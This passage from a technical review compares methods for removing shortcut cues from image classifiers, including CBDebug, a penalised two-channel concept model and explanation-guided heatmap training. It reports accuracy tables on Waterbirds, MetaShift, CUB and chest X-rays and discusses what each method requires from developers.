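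Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring image patches, and for a post-hoc CBM that scores written concepts with CLIP. The second dataset, MetaShift, contains photos of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
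| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

CBDebug did best in all four comparisons, though its 51.9% result had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. Reweighting without the altered images scored slightly higher in that comparison, at 55.6%. The students disagreed about which written concepts to remove, and their average agreement on Waterbirds was 51%. When the language model GPT-3.5 made the choices, it removed more concepts than the students, and worst-group accuracy reached 58.3%.

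To judge the explanations, the researchers listed the post-hoc CBM's most important concepts. After ordinary retraining, "water" and "bamboo" had replaced some of the deleted scenery concepts. After CBDebug, the top concepts for water birds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape".

This list looks much better, but the researchers did not check whether the concept scores respond to wings or beaks. CBDebug cannot have improved the scores in this model, because it refits only the label predictor. For PIP-Net, CBDebug retrains the whole network, so the concepts can change. The researchers show that patches of bamboo disappeared from PIP-Net's most active concepts, which is more encouraging, but they did not test the new concepts by covering or altering parts of the birds.

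### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

CBDebug works only if the shortcut appears in the list of concepts and someone recognises it. The method in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from concepts that experts trust. The model has one channel for those concepts and another for anything else in the image that helps to predict the label. A penalty discourages the model from using the second channel when the first is enough.

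Suppose the target equals "bill" plus "body shape", where "bill" is a trusted concept and "body shape" is missing from the list. Suppose also that the amount of water always equals the value for "bill" in training. Any rule of the following form then fits the data perfectly:

(1 − t) · bill + body shape + t · water

An ordinary penalty on squared weights is smallest at *t* = 0.5, so the model relies partly on water. Wang and colleagues use a different penalty:

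A + √(A² + B²)

Here *A* is the sum of the absolute weights in the second channel, and *B* is the length of the list of weights for the trusted concepts. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 3.08, and at *t* = 0 it falls to its minimum of 2.41. The model drops the water but keeps the body shape, which it needs in order to fit the data.

The researchers tested the method on CUB by adding grainy noise to the photographs. The amount of noise was correlated with the concepts and therefore with the species.

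| Model | Accuracy with the noise shortcut | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Both channels, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Both channels, with penalty | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The penalised model was as accurate as the standard network when the shortcut held and 19 points more accurate without it. It was also more accurate than the CBM on both sets, because the CBM could use only the listed concepts. These are overall accuracies, not worst-group accuracies.

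The method depends on two assumptions that nobody can check without knowing the shortcut. The trusted concept scores must not respond to the shortcut, and the shortcut must provide no information about the label beyond what those concepts provide. In the main test, the researchers satisfied the first assumption by training the concept predictor on images in which noise was unrelated to species. When they trained it on fully biased images instead, the method's advantage disappeared. Ordinary photographs may often violate the first assumption, since audits have found that scores for birds' attributes can vary with the species or the scene. The second assumption fails whenever a bird is so distant that the pond provides useful extra evidence of its species.

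Wang and colleagues also tried a case that broke the second assumption. They trained networks to detect fluid in the lungs, using chest X-rays selected so that the condition was correlated with being male. All the methods did worse when the correlation was reversed in the test data, though the penalised model was still the best. Its first channel held 2,048 internal values from a network that detects enlarged hearts, and a doctor couldn't read those values as an explanation. On CUB, the trusted concepts have names but what the second channel has learned does not, and Wang and colleagues accept that experts would need to examine it.

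### Training on heatmaps

Another approach treats the heatmap as part of the training objective. In explanation-guided learning, developers supply a mask of the object and add a second term to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · guidance loss

The guidance loss may be high when the heatmap highlights pixels outside the mask. Researchers hope that a model with a better heatmap will also use better evidence. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this by measuring the heatmaps and the model's behaviour separately.

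The images were photographs with small pictures of clothing pasted onto them and one of three shortcuts added: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background linked to the class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a shortcut assigned at random would match in 10%.

The researchers compared four kinds of guidance. Two act on the heatmap, one by penalising highlights outside the object and the other by rewarding a close match with the mask. The other two use the mask to make new training images. One adds pictures of the object on a plain background, and the other trains the network to make low-confidence predictions when the object is missing.

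For each trained network, they measured:

- **Accuracy** on images in which the shortcut was random.
- **Reliance**, calculated as accuracy on images showing only the object minus accuracy on images showing only the shortcut.
- **Plausibility**, mainly the share of the heatmap that falls on the object.
- **Faithfulness**, tested by altering the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and, separately, those it ranks lowest. If the heatmap is faithful, the prediction should change much sooner in the first case.

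Guiding the heatmap increased the share of it that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Adding pictures of the object alone worked better, with average accuracy gains of up to 4.8 points and a clearer shift towards the object. It helped most with the coloured square and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less with the tint, because cutting out an object does not remove the colour laid over it.

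Better-looking heatmaps were therefore poor evidence that a model's behaviour had changed. Changing the behaviour also did not reliably make heatmaps more faithful. When the background matched the class in 95% of images, training on the object alone improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, but all six heatmap methods tested became less faithful.

Dembinsky and colleagues explain a similar result for the coloured square. The original model relied heavily on the square, so a heatmap that highlighted it was faithful. Combining all four kinds of guidance shifted the heatmap towards the clothing faster than it shifted the model's reliance, so the new heatmap looked better but reflected the remaining reliance on the square less accurately. As in other masking tests, altering the pixels may itself also have disturbed the network.

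These detailed results come from a small network trained from scratch on artificial images. A larger pretrained network led to similar overall conclusions but had less room for improvement. The researchers also chose λ by accuracy on images with a random shortcut, which a developer without such images could not do.

### What developers have to know in advance

| Method | What developers must supply | What the trials measured |
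|---|---|---|
| Group-robust training | A group label for every training image | Worst-group accuracy |
| Last-layer retraining | A smaller set with all groups represented | Worst-group accuracy |
| OCCAM | A segmentation model and a way to select the object | Accuracy, including in the worst group |
| Anchor training | Cut-out objects of the same general kind | Worst-group accuracy |
| CBDebug | A concept list that includes the shortcut, and someone to mark it | Worst-group accuracy and lists of top concepts |
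| Penalised second channel | Trusted concepts that do not respond to the shortcut | Accuracy with and without the shortcut |
| Explanation-guided learning | A mask of the object in each training image | Accuracy, reliance, plausibility and faithfulness |

Object masks are often the easiest of these to obtain, because software can produce them and nobody has to name the shortcut. Zaazou and Thomas came within 3% of their full result with as few as 50 cut-out objects. Developers can also use masks to randomise the backgrounds of the example images used to fit concept vectors. But masks help only when the cue lies outside the object. A chest drain can lie across the lung, so a mask of the lung would leave part of the drain visible. For that shortcut, developers need labels that record which patients have a drain, or a "chest drain" concept that someone can mark.

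For correlated concepts, the loss weighting of Heidemann and colleagues needs accurate concept labels for the images that break the correlation.

Methods described as needing no group labels may still need them for choosing settings. One such method trains a model twice, giving extra weight the second time to images it misclassified the first time. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* tested this method on Waterbirds with PIP-Net and chose its settings by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to. Worst-group accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 71.9% for the original model.
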